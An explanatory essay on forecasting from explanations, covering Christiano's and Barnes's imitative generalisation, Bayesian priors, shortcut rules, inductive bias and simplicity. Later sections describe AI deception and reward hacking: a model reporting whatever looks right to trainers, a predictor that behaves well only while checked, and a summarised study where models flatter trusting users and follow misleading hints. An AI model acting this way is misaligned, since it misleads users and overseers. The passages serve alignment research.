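# Forecasting from an explanation of past data, and when to trust the explanation

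## Why fitting the past does not settle the future

Forecasting from an explanation takes two steps. A person or program first looks for an explanation of cases with known outcomes, and someone then uses it to predict outcomes that are still unknown. For example, an economist might study forty years of recessions, conclude that interest rates and household debt explain most of them, and use those two quantities to forecast next year. AI researchers call this "learning the prior" or "imitative generalisation". Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed it in 2020, and Beth Barnes wrote up a simplified version the following year. In their scheme, a search finds candidate explanations, a person judges them and predicts from the best one, and a neural network learns to imitate that person's answers.

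The *past cases*, $D$, are questions with known answers. The *new cases*, $D^*$, are the questions to predict, and they may differ in kind from the past ones. An *explanation*, $Z$, is a set of assumptions, rules and estimates that a person can use to predict cases. It may be a text, a program or a network with notes attached. The *evaluator* is the person who judges an explanation and predicts from it, alone or with AI help.

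Ordinary machine learning doesn't use an explanation. An engineer adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the known answers in $D$, then runs it on $D^*$. This takes less effort and works very well for many purposes. But many rules or explanations can match the same past cases and still disagree about new ones. Anyone who forecasts therefore relies on some preference among rules that fit the past equally well, even if they never write it down.

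### A tie that the past cases cannot break

Bayes' rule shows where the preference enters. It gives the probability of an explanation after somebody has counted the evidence:

$$P(Z \mid D) = \frac{\text{Prior}(Z) \times P(D \mid Z)}{P(D)}$$

$\text{Prior}(Z)$, the *prior* or plausibility, is the probability the evaluator gives the explanation before looking at how well it fits. $P(D \mid Z)$, the *likelihood* or fit, is the probability the known answers would have if the explanation were true. The result on the left is the *posterior*. $P(D)$ is the same for every explanation, so it drops out when we compare two of them.

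Suppose an evaluator initially considers one explanation a hundred times as plausible as its rival. If the rival makes the known answers a thousand times as probable as the first explanation does, the rival ends up ten times as plausible. But if both make the known answers equally probable, the first explanation remains a hundred times as plausible, no matter how many such answers the evaluator collects.

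*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) illustrates this kind of tie with photographs of dogs. Someone wants to label the photographs by breed and has a labelled collection to learn from. Every husky in that collection is on snow, but some huskies in the unlabelled photographs are on grass. One rule labels a dog "husky" if it is large, fluffy and wolf-like. Another does so if the lower half of the picture contains a lot of white pixels. Both rules do equally well on the labelled photographs, but they give different labels to huskies on grass.

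The white-pixel rule is a *shortcut*, a rule that fits the past cases through an accidental feature and fails when that feature changes. One labelled husky on grass would expose it, but ten thousand more huskies on snow would not, because each of those raises the fit of both rules by the same amount. Telling the rules apart therefore depends on which cases the record contains, and in Barnes's story nobody has a label for the deciding case.

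A person can easily choose the sensible rule here because of a prior belief that breed names refer to animals and not to the ground under them. Barnes claims only that a network's prior likely does not favour that rule. This thought experiment is convenient because people know what huskies look like and could give the labellers a guide.

### Why random test cases do not reveal the problem

The usual way to check a trained network is to test it on past cases held back from training. If the held-back cases and the later ones are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed, or random draws from the same pool), a good test score is evidence of good average performance later, regardless of why the rule works. If every husky in the pool stands on snow, the white-pixel rule labels huskies correctly and will keep doing so as long as the pool stays the same.

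A *distribution shift* is a change in the pool, such as when the snow melts or the questions move from last year to next year. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) describe current language models as still brittle under such changes and point out that the established corrections deal only with the part of a shift that shows up in observed variables. For example, an engineer can adjust for snow only if someone recorded the background of each photograph.

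In general, a cleverer learning method cannot get round this by reading more out of the same data. Three unlabelled photographs, each either of a husky or not, can be labelled in eight ways, and each way fits some rule that also agrees with every past label. If all eight are equally probable, any answer a method gives for one photograph is right in four of them. This is the idea behind David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem (1996). *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) loosely summarises the theorem as the claim that no learning algorithm beats another on average if any function at all could have generated the data. Nelson Goodman made a related point in philosophy with his riddle of induction.

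Learning is still possible despite the theorem, because the possible rules are not all equally likely to hold in the world. A method can do well by favouring the sort of rule that tends to hold. Its *inductive bias* is whatever makes it favour one rule over another that fits the data equally well. An evaluator with an explanation gets this bias from the prior, while a network gets it from its architecture, its training procedure and chance.

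### Equal scores, different rules

*Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which models with the same test loss behaved very differently on inputs outside the training data. The researchers trained small language models on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings follow two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the models openings such as "abaa", which already break the ordering rule, and checked whether the completed strings still had matching counts. Under ordinary training, 43.7 per cent did. Two further sets of models, one with extra training meant to encourage this behaviour and one with extra training meant to spoil it, reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently on these openings. This was possible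 because openings like "abaa" have probability zero in the training pool, so the test loss doesn't depend on how a model completes them.

Networks with similar final losses can generalize differently even when researchers don't interfere with the training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) varied only the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data. They trained 278 networks on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without supplying coordinates. The final losses all fell within a 5 per cent band. They then trained each network on a new task, computing angles between cities, using only sets of cities that were all in the Americas or all outside them. On sets that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

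Neither accuracy on familiar held-out cases nor the original loss would have identified the networks that did well on mixed sets. Median accuracy on the familiar cases was 0.89, and networks that failed on mixed sets did as well on them as those that succeeded. Only 15 of the 278 networks reached 0.30 on mixed sets, and only two of those were among the 27 with the lowest original loss. When Yang and Park fed the true coordinates into networks in a separate version of the set-up, accuracy on mixed sets rose from 0.17 to 0.90, while shuffled coordinates left it at 0.17. So the internal map of the world made the difference. This synthetic world is small, and the numbers can't be assumed to hold for large commercial models. Still, the networks' inductive bias varied from seed to seed, which is evidence against treating it as fixed and knowable.

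Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions it had not seen. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. They got five different formulas across five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law of gravity. In three of the five, the force did not depend on distance.

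In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that a few design choices determine what a network trained on orbits learns. They gave the network continuous coordinates, added noise during training and varied how many past positions it received. With a hundred positions, its internal state encoded the shape of an ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's description of orbits, while with two it encoded gravitational force almost perfectly, as in Newton's. The Keplerian networks predicted better, so choosing by prediction error would have favoured the networks that fit a curve over those that encoded the force. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian networks to predict better in situations unlike the training data, which is reasonable, but they present this as speculation.

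More varied data can help even when the model's design stays the same. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) studied small models learning abstract rules. In the training data, particular tokens (the units of text a model reads) were associated with particular roles, so a model could rely on that association instead of learning the rule. When the association held in every example, models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed once the roles were reversed, but models trained with a larger vocabulary passed. This is encouraging, but the no-free-lunch point still applies, because the variety helped through the way these networks respond to it. Designers also still match methods and their biases to datasets largely by trial and error, according to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), and more principled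 approaches are mostly confined to toy settings.

### The wrong prior as a safety problem

Christiano's 2020 argument starts from the premise that fitting a network to past cases amounts to using a strange prior. Depending on the details of training, the process may select the network with the smallest weights or the one that the training procedure reaches most easily. Neither criterion selects anything close to what a thoughtful person would believe after studying the same record. Networks therefore need more data than they should, and they generalise in ways people would not endorse.

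This may not be a *safety* problem, because if everybody builds AI from neural networks, careful and careless builders alike will get the same odd prior. Christiano answers that the mismatch may hurt more on some questions than on others, and that systems with simple goals may never need to answer the questions where it hurts most.

The hard questions are those whose answers nobody can check. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) contrasts "What will Alice say?" with "What is Alice thinking?", and "Will the machine break tomorrow?" with "Is there hidden damage in this component?" A model that predicts Alice's words well may represent her thoughts, because they help explain the words, but training it to report them is a separate problem. Its trainers can reward correct answers where they can check, and plausible, consistent answers where they can't. A policy of honestly reporting what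 the model has inferred about Alice then does no better than a policy of giving whatever answers will look right to the trainers.

This is the husky problem again, but worse, because here the cases that would expose the bad policy will never come with labels. Christiano thinks the bad policy may also be the simpler of the two. It needs only the substitution and knowledge of people that a capable model has anyway, while honest reporting needs extra machinery to turn internal representations into words. A weak model would be poor at guessing what looks right, so on this argument the danger grows with capability.

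Theory gives some support to the idea that a simpler explanation can beat a true one. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) draws on a result about Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. The penalty for inaccuracy grows in proportion to the number of past cases, $n$, while the penalty for complexity grows only with $\log n$. The more accurate solution therefore wins with enough data, but until then a simpler one can win even if it fits the past cases slightly less well. The result concerns the Bayesian posterior, and whether ordinary training follows it is a hypothesis.

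Christiano offers no experiment for his claim and calls the argument pretty informal. He notes one point against it, which is that honest answers would take less computation because the bad policy has to infer the truth and then select an answer. He did not see how to exploit this without giving up performance. The argument also assumes that an accurate model contains the knowledge we want from it. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, by Alex Flint, describes an imagined world with machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics, where somebody trains an accurate predictor of planetary motion. Christiano worries that knowledge inside such a model would stay inaccessible, but the accurate predictor in the experiment by Vafa and colleagues seems not to have contained Newton's law.

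Christiano argues that this problem, if it is real, becomes dangerous when people care about facts they cannot check, those facts confer a competitive advantage, and some AI systems can exploit them to pursue their own goals. A system that maximises something easy to measure could then outcompete the people who need to know whether things are really going well. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a commentary on the proposal, likewise traces part of the problem to the network's inductive biases.

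His other worry, which is much more speculative, concerns *universal priors*, which give some probability to every computer program that could have produced the data. For any rival prior that a computer could calculate, a universal prior assigns every possible dataset at least some fixed fraction of the probability the rival assigns it. The choice of prior hardly matters with unlimited data, but it can matter with limited data because that fraction may be tiny. In a clumsy programming language where every character has to appear ten times, for example, a 1,000-character program takes 10,000 characters. But if an interpreter for a normal language takes, say, 100 characters before repetition, one can write the interpreter in 1,000 characters and then the program in another 1,000. The shortest explanation of the data then includes the interpreter, and with it a better prior.

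Christiano suspects that the most efficient good prior may be a reasoning agent that tries to predict well, because such an agent, unlike a randomly drawn program, can work out which hypotheses make sense. But many different goals would give an agent a reason to predict accurately while somebody is checking, but not afterwards. Christiano thinks the same problem could arise in neural networks, because they too can express a very broad range of rules, though he considers it unclear how serious it is in practice. No experiment described here gives evidence about this. One early objection was that any method able to keep hidden goals out of trained networks would also remove this danger, and that a human-like prior may be much harder to build than the network's own.

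He preferred to fix the prior itself, so that no predictor within it could do better than the system as a whole. To do this, he drew on human judgement about which explanations are plausible, which first has to be put into a form a computer can search against.

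## How an explanation is scored and then used to predict

Christiano built the scheme up from two easier problems. In the easiest, there are few past cases and few new ones, so a person can read the whole record, draw lessons from it and answer each new question. This takes no machine learning, and the person generalizes from old cases to new ones in whatever way she finds sensible.

In the second case the record is still short enough to read, but there are, say, a million new questions, far too many to pay people to forecast. The organisation can draw a few thousand at random, pay people to forecast those, and train a network to predict what the people would have answered about the rest. People have already worked out what the past implies about the future, so the network only interpolates between their answers to questions from the same pool. Not all of the generalisation comes from people,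 as one early reader pointed out, because two networks with different architectures would interpolate slightly differently. But Christiano's claim was about the step from one kind of case to another, and people do take that step. Rare errors are still possible with random sampling, and a later section discusses them.

The full scheme is for records too large for anyone to read, with perhaps billions of cases. In place of the record, the evaluator gets a few pages of background material, the explanation $Z$. For economic forecasting, these pages might contain some models for extrapolating trends, a few important assumptions and guesses at a wide range of quantities. The evaluator can judge how believable the pages are on their face, or she can assume they are true and work out what they imply about one particular question. She never has to think about more than one past case at a time. A computer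 adds up the results and searches for the explanation that scores best.

In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Barnes used *debate*, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite answers before a human judge, to explain how such a document helps. Suppose one debater claims that a physics problem is easier to solve with conservation of energy, and the other prefers to add up the forces. Each debater's only argument is its experience with many problems. The judge would have to go back through all those problems to settle the matter, and do it again whenever a similar claim came up. With imitative generalisation, a search goes through the record once and produces a document that anyone can consult to see which method suits which problems.

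### The score

The search looks for the explanation with the highest value of

$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,\,y) \in D} \log P(y \mid x, Z)$$

Here $x$ is a past question, $y$ is its known answer, and $P(y \mid x, Z)$ is the probability the evaluator assigns to that answer when she assumes $Z$ is true. The first term is plausibility and the second is fit. The best-scoring explanation is $Z^*$.

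*Notes on Learning the Prior* derives this from Bayes' rule. If the past cases are independent given $Z$, the probability of the record is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and doesn't change which explanation scores highest.

The independence assumption can fail in ordinary data. If a collection contains fifty photographs of one husky from a single afternoon, the sum counts them as fifty pieces of evidence, although together they provide little more evidence than one photograph would.

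The score uses natural logarithms, so its units are called *nats*. A known answer leaves the score unchanged if the evaluator gave it probability 1, lowers it by 0.69 nats if she gave it 0.5, and lowers it by 4.6 nats if she gave it 0.01. An explanation's score therefore falls sharply when it leads her to be confidently wrong. If it leads her to give probability zero to something that happened, its score becomes minus infinity and cannot recover. A lead of one nat over another explanation means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a lead of 6.9 nats means 1,000 to 1.

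It may seem roundabout to ask for plausibility and fit separately. Why not ask people directly which explanation best accounts for the record? The trouble is that they would have to take in the record first, and the scheme exists because they can't. People can supply the two kinds of judgement that Bayes' rule needs, each about something small, and leave the combining to a machine. (The formula as written picks a single winner. Christiano meant $Z$ to be able to express uncertainty within itself, for example by giving a range for a quantity, and whether to keep one explanation or many is a question for later.)

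### Gathering the judgements

A search might try millions of candidate explanations against millions of past cases, and no workforce could judge every combination. The procedure in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* therefore uses networks that imitate the judges:

1. People answer two kinds of question: how plausible is this explanation, and how plausible is this answer to this question if the explanation is true? Engineers train one network to imitate the plausibility judgements and another to imitate the fit judgements.
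2. A search looks for the explanation with the highest total score according to those two networks.
3. While the search runs, people judge explanations close to the current candidate, and engineers retrain both networks on the new judgements.
4. The search settles on $Z^*$. People then label a random sample of the new cases with $Z^*$ in hand.
5. Engineers train a third network, the *imitator*, on those labels and use it to answer the remaining new cases.

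The third step matters because a network trained to imitate human judgements about one set of explanations may be badly wrong about others, and a search for high scores tends to find the ones the network overrates. Fresh human judgements near the current candidate correct these errors. Christiano pointed out that the fit network then only has to be accurate in a small neighbourhood of the current $Z$, which may not be much harder than ordinary prediction. Barnes adds that in practice the three networks would share weights.

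According to Barnes, the new cases should get correct labels as long as the networks can learn the human judgements from plenty of random samples. If they can't, the result will depend on a mix of human and network ability. Whether the labels are correct also depends on $Z^*$ being right, which none of the five steps ensures. When the networks learn well, the steps give approximately the answer a person would give after reading $Z^*$.

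### Why people compare pairs

Few people can look at several pages of assumptions and report that their probability is one in ten million. Barnes considers it unreasonable to ask. Instead, people see two explanations and choose the more plausible one, or see two possible data points and choose the one that is more likely if the explanation is true. Engineers then fit numerical scores to the choices. A common formula for this gives the chance that a person prefers $Z_1$ to $Z_2$ as

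$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of the two explanations.

The search only requires the relative plausibility of explanations, for example that one is 1,000 times as plausible as another, because adding the same constant to every explanation's log prior doesn't change which one scores highest. For a yes-or-no question, a ratio also determines the probability. If "husky" is 19 times as likely as "not a husky", its probability is 0.95.

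Bare choices show which explanation people prefer, but not by how much. Under the formula above, the gap between two scores depends on how often people choose one explanation over the other. If everybody finds $Z_1$ slightly more plausible than $Z_2$, the choices look the same as if everybody found it a million times more plausible. This is a problem because the search adds plausibility to fit, so both must be in the same units. Christiano suggested that people might report a ratio instead, which avoids the problem to the extent that their ratios are meaningful.

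Another option is to infer the prior from how people generalise. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a model that does this for concepts expressed in ordinary language. The data record what fraction of people judged a new item to belong to the same concept as a few given examples. The model weighs many candidate concepts by their prior and their fit to the examples, and predicts whether the new item belongs. The prior is then adjusted until the predictions match the human fractions as closely as possible. This means no one has to specify how plausible each concept is, or how much more plausible one is than another. The model only partly resembles Christiano's scheme, because no person applies the explanation. Instead, a language model translates each concept into a computer program, which is run to determine whether an item belongs.

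### The huskies with numbers

The two husky rules can illustrate, with invented numbers, how much a plausibility judgement matters when the record is large. Suppose the evaluator gives each known label a probability of 0.95 when she assumes the snow rule is true, and 0.93 when she assumes the wolf-like rule is true. A gap like this could easily arise, because white pixels are easier to recognise than a resemblance to wolves, so she can apply the snow rule with more confidence. Suppose also that, before counting the labels, she considers the wolf-like rule 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule.

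The wolf-like rule starts with a lead of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats. Each photograph takes away $\ln(0.95/0.93) \approx 0.0213$ nats.

| Labelled photographs | Rule in the lead | Lead in nats | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | wolf-like | 6.9 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 100 | wolf-like | 4.8 | about 120 to 1 |
| 325 | about level | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 1,000 | snow | 14.4 | about 1.7 million to 1 |

The snow rule overtakes the wolf-like rule after about 325 photographs, and its lead keeps growing from there. A much stronger prior for the wolf-like rule would only delay this. If the evaluator favoured that rule by a million to one, the snow rule would need about 650 photographs to overtake it, twice as many.

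Prior odds of $K$ to 1 can keep an explanation ahead of a rival over $n$ past cases only if the rival fits better by less than $(\ln K)/n$ nats per case on average. With a million past cases and odds of 1,000 to 1, that is about 0.000007 nats, a difference in probability of less than one part in 100,000. Plausibility can therefore settle the choice only between explanations that fit almost equally well. The two rules in Barnes's story fit exactly equally well, which is the most favourable case for the scheme. If a shortcut fits even slightly better, the human prior should not be expected to outweigh a long record.

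One photograph of a different kind can affect the score more than a strong prior. Suppose the record contains a single husky on grass, and the evaluator gives its label a probability of 0.05 under the snow rule and 0.93 under the wolf-like rule. That photograph moves the score by 2.9 nats towards the wolf-like rule, which cancels the effect of about 137 huskies on snow.

The search could also find an explanation better than either rule. More detail about ears and tails might raise the fit of the wolf-like rule to 0.95 or above, and the choice would again depend on plausibility. Or an explanation could describe the dog and add that whoever took these particular photographs happened to take the huskies in winter. The evaluator could then use the snow as a clue to the past labels without expecting it to help with new photographs. One reason to search well is that a plausible but unfinished explanation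 can lose to a shortcut that its finished version would have beaten.

The same arithmetic penalises an explanation that just lists the known labels, which fits perfectly but is useless for new cases. If the evaluator would otherwise give each label an even chance, she should give a list of 100 particular labels a prior of $0.5^{100}$, which lowers its score by 69 nats. The wolf-like rule loses only 7.3 nats of fit over the same 100 photographs. Memorising answers therefore gives no advantage, as long as people lower their plausibility judgement for every arbitrary entry.

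### The imitator never sees the outcomes

The three networks in Barnes's procedure train on human judgments, not on what happened. The first learns what people find plausible, the second learns how people apply an explanation to a past case, and the imitator learns what people answer about new cases when given $Z^*$. The known answers in $D$ are used only in the sum that scores candidate explanations.

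One reader of the proposal worried that a large network would store extra facts about the world and use them to predict better. Christiano replied that it would gain nothing by doing so. Suppose the search has gone wrong and $Z^*$ contains the snow rule. A person following it labels a husky on grass "not a husky". If the imitator uses stored facts about huskies to correctly answer "husky", it mispredicts the person's label, so training pushes it away from that answer. The evaluator does use her own knowledge, such as what a dog is, but anything that can be learned only from the record has to reach the predictions through $Z$.

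The explanation has to contain a great many facts. Christiano gave the height of the Eiffel Tower as an example when he spoke to Filan in December 2021. Nobody can work it out by splitting the question into simpler ones and thinking about each of them; somebody has to go and look. An ordinary network picks up countless facts like this from its training data, and people can match the network only if the explanation contains them. Christiano described $Z$ as a big reference manual that people should trust as if a benevolent author had written it to help them with the task. If the task is to predict the next word of a web page, engineers search for the manual with which *people* predict the word best, instead of training a network to predict it.

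### A rationale can be good and still carry nothing

Another reader asked whether a simpler method would work: training an oracle, a system that answers questions about the future, to explain each prediction it makes. Training would reward the oracle for accurate predictions and penalise it for explanations that sound fishy. This appears to reward the same two things, fit and plausibility.

The difference is that nothing ties the oracle's explanation to its prediction. It might label photographs by their white pixels and attach the text "large, fluffy and wolf-like" to every husky. On the past cases the labels are correct and the text is sensible, so it gets a full score. But given a photograph of a husky on grass, with few white pixels, it answers "malamute" and attaches an equally sensible text about malamutes. Someone who had read all its earlier explanations would have had no reason to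 expect this error.

In imitative generalisation, a person with no other guide to the breeds reads the text and chooses labels based on it. If the text describes a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, she will label the husky on grass correctly. The snow rule could affect her labels only if it were in the text, where the people judging plausibility would also see it. Changing the explanation changes her predictions, whereas the oracle's text is only a rationale that could be replaced without changing any labels.

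Barnes described a loophole to Filan in which a candidate explanation is just an instruction to copy the output of some big neural network. This explanation fits the past cases exactly as well as the network does and carries the prediction in the sense just given, but the evaluator understands nothing, and the network's inductive bias again determines the predictions. Barnes said the human prior has to penalize "just believe this big neural network". Any explanation that pulled some structure out of the network and showed it to the evaluator should then score higher. She thought this sounded achievable but was very confused about how to represent explanations to make it happen.

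The husky calculation suggests that penalising blind trust in the network won't be enough. If people consider blind trust a billion times less plausible than the best explanation they can read, the penalty is 20.7 nats. A network that fits better by just 0.01 nats per case makes up that penalty after about 2,100 cases. A readable explanation therefore has to come very close to the network's accuracy on the past cases, or the search will favour trusting the network. Barnes described the core hard problem as finding a form of explanation that is about as easy to optimise as a neural network and that a person can still engage with.

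### What has become of the proposal

Christiano saw two serious obstacles from the start. First, finding $Z^*$ might be much harder than fitting a network to the data, in which case nobody would use the method. Second, the forecasts would be "human-level" only in a restrictive sense, worse than those of a person who had spent years practising on the data. He regarded the first as a problem for machine-learning research and was relatively optimistic about it. To address the second, he wanted explanations far too large for one person to read, with AI systems to help people use them.

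In April 2021 Barnes told Filan that they had nothing in mind "that actually seems like it would work", though versions too impractical to run would do roughly the right thing. By December Christiano no longer thought a plain-text manual could hold what a large network learns, and he was spending most of his time on how to translate between a network's concepts and a person's. Research on the scheme had slowed by 2022, when *Notes on Learning the Prior* was written. The *Notes* reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, had both come to expect an explanation that looks much like the network's own weights. If so, the scheme may turn into a form of interpretability research, which examines the insides of a trained network to work out what it has learned. The *Notes* also discusses whether it is time to give up on the scheme, and its author was unsure.

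There is no known direct test of the full scheme, with human plausibility judgements, a search and an imitator, though one may exist under another name. People were still linking to Barnes's write-up in June 2026, when a reader commenting on a related paper called the idea theoretically promising but underspecified, and knew of no empirical work on it.

A related paper, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), by Caleb Biddulph and colleagues, studies *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. When a model learns to do this through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the strategy is stored in its weights, where nobody can read it. Biddulph and colleagues kept the weights fixed and optimized the model's written instructions instead. One language model attempts many tasks under the current instructions, a reward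 function scores the attempts, and a second language model studies the results and proposes new instructions. The process repeats, keeping the instructions that score best.

These instructions correspond to $Z$, and the model following them corresponds to the evaluator. However, the search has no human prior and uses reward instead of fit to known answers.

The researchers built three settings with deliberate flaws. In one, half the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following it. In another, simulated users presented mistaken or speculative ideas, and the reward favoured agreeing with users who trusted AI uncritically and correcting sceptical ones. In the third, a model built chains of words and then criticised its own work, and admitting flaws could lower its grade.

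Instructions that caused frequent hacking openly described the hacking in a large majority of cases. In the setting with trusting and sceptical users, for example, the instructions explained how to tell the two groups apart and which one to agree with. In all three settings, models that had learned to hack at similar rates through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. These results support the idea that an explanation that produces the behaviour is more informative than a rationale that accompanies it. The comparison somewhat favours the instructions, because the researchers chose settings where a model can hack without reasoning about it in writing.

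The behaviour was written into the instructions, so editing them changed it. When a language model deleted the passages about hacking, hacking generally fell and performance on the real task rose. Editing the instructions after the search partly substitutes for using a human prior during it.

The method also missed things. In an early version of the word-chain setting, the model often left out the self-criticism before any optimisation, so the instructions did not need to mention it. An explanation could omit an evaluator's habits for the same reason. Some harmless-looking instructions left after the edit also still caused hacking. A line telling the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make it endorse users' delusions, although the line did not tell it to agree with anyone. A person judging that line for plausibility might well have accepted it.

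In two of the three settings, none of the readable instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Showing the second model examples from a model already trained by reinforcement learning narrowed the gap.

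## What makes an explanation plausible before the data are counted

Christiano's scheme accepts the evaluator's plausibility judgements without giving a rule for making them. Two sensible people could easily read the same ten pages and assign plausibilities that differ by a factor of a thousand. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several standards the evaluator might apply. Simplicity is the oldest and the most developed mathematically.

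### What flexibility costs

Suppose someone flips a coin ten times, gets six heads, and writes down the exact order of the results. One explanation is that the coin is fair. Another is that it has an unknown bias, with every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" equally likely before the first flip.

A fair coin produces this sequence, like any other sequence of ten, with probability $(1/2)^{10} = 1/1024$. For the unknown bias, we have to average over all the values $p$ that the chance of heads could take:

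$$\int_0^1 p^6(1-p)^4\,dp = \frac{6!\,4!}{11!} = \frac{1}{2310}$$

The same number can be found without calculus. If every bias is equally likely, all eleven totals from zero to ten heads are equally probable. Exactly six heads occur in 210 different sequences, so each of those sequences has probability $1/(11 \times 210)$. A fair coin gives every sequence probability $1/1024$, so six heads favor the fair coin by about 2.3 to 1. Only ten sequences contain nine heads, so that result favors the unknown bias by about 9.3 to 1.

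| Heads in ten flips | Probability if fair | Probability if bias unknown | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 1/2,772 | fair, 2.7 to 1 |
| 6 | 1/1,024 | 1/2,310 | fair, 2.3 to 1 |
| 7 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,320 | fair, 1.3 to 1 |
| 8 | 1/1,024 | 1/495 | unknown bias, 2.1 to 1 |
| 9 | 1/1,024 | 1/110 | unknown bias, 9.3 to 1 |

The fair coin does better on six heads because the fit of the unknown bias is an average over all the biases it allows, and many of those make six heads unlikely. They lower the average even though one of the allowed biases, a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, fits the flips 1.22 times as well as a fair coin. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that a flexible model spreads its probability over a large range of possible observations, so it may give little to the ones that occur.

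*It's all in your head* (2026) traces the history of this idea. In 1921 Wrinch and Jeffreys favoured simpler models by giving them higher priors. Later statisticians noticed that Bayes' rule already penalizes complexity automatically, and in 1988 Gull separated this penalty from the goodness of fit as an "Occam factor". For six heads in ten tosses, the best-fitting bias fits 1.22 times as well as a fair coin, but multiplying by the Occam factor of 0.36 reduces this to 0.44, which favours the fair coin. For nine heads, the advantage is 39.7 and the factor is 0.235, which leaves an advantage of 9.3. *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection* (2019) relates the penalty to how much the data concentrate belief in a small region of the possibilities. After six heads, belief is about 2.8 times as dense around 60 per cent as it was before, and the Occam factor of 0.36 is the reciprocal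 of this increase.

The automatic penalty comes from averaging over the unknown quantity. Christiano's search maximises instead, and the evaluator looks at one past case at a time. If she assumes the coin's bias is unknown and judges each flip separately, she gives heads a probability of one half every time. Over ten flips, these probabilities multiply to 1/1024, however many heads there were. The fair-coin explanation gets the same score, so the score can't be used to choose between the two.

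*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a paper on how to judge accounts of what happens inside a neural network, splits the logarithm of the fit in two. "Descriptiveness" is the fit to each observation taken alone, and "co-explanation" is what an explanation adds by tying observations together. The whole 9.3 to 1 advantage of the unknown bias after nine heads is co-explanation, which a sum over separate cases leaves out.

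The search can avoid this by proposing a specific bias, such as "heads nine times in ten". That explanation fits nine heads in ten tosses 39.7 times as well as the fair coin does, so the evaluator has to account for the convenient choice of number when she judges its plausibility. If she considers a biased coin as plausible as a fair one, and divides that plausibility equally among nine values from 10 to 90 per cent, the lead shrinks to 4.4 to 1. She is then putting in the penalty by hand, as Wrinch and Jeffreys did in 1921.

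The usual way to set the prior is by *description length*. If writing down an explanation $Z$ in a chosen language takes $L(Z)$ bits, then $\text{Prior}(Z) = 2^{-L(Z)}$. Each extra bit halves the plausibility and lowers the score by 0.69 nats, so twenty bits of additional assumptions make an explanation about a million times less plausible. Fit can also be measured in bits. If an explanation gives a known answer probability $q$, recording that answer with the help of the explanation takes another $-\log_2 q$ bits. The best-scoring explanation is then the one that minimizes the total bits needed to write down the explanation and record the known answers.

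Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish this measure from two others, the number of entities an explanation assumes and the length of the shortest program that generates it. The measures can rank explanations differently. A drawback of counting entities is that a very complicated entity counts the same as a trivial one.

One argument that short explanations are true more often is that plausibilities must add up to one, so across infinitely many explanations they must eventually shrink as explanations get longer. This is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer the shorter of two fairly short explanations.

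Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, examine what mathematicians have proved about simplicity and prediction. The classical theorems concern a whole *class* of rules fixed before seeing the data, such as all the straight lines that could divide a set of points in two. If the class has limited flexibility and the cases are drawn independently from the same distribution, then with enough cases the error on past data is probably close to the error on new data for every rule in the class at once. Simpler classes have stronger guarantees. Modern neural networks belong to classes so flexible that these guarantees are uninformative, yet the networks often predict well even after fitting their training data perfectly. Recent explanations appeal to the simplicity of the *individual* network that training selects, measured for instance by small weights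 or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects those properties with good prediction, so calling them "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the world look like an established principle.

An evaluator who prefers the shorter of two explanations makes the same kind of assumption, which may well be a good one. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, had earlier reached a similar conclusion about Solomonoff prediction, an idealised method that gives more weight to shorter computer programs. He concluded that the method does not prove Occam's razor, as some people think it does, because its supposed preference for simplicity is better seen as a specific assumption built into the method.

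### Simple in which language

Description length also depends on the language. An equation that is short in one coordinate system may be long in another, and Nelson Goodman's riddle is an extreme example. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But an emerald first examined after that date will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

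Whether "green" or "grue" is simpler depends on the language you start with. In English, the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But for people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, "green" means "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", so it is "green" that needs the date. If mentioning the date takes twenty bits, English speakers favour green emeralds by a million to one, and the other group favours grue emeralds by the same margin. Examining emeralds before the date would not change either group's odds, because both hypotheses predict the same observations.

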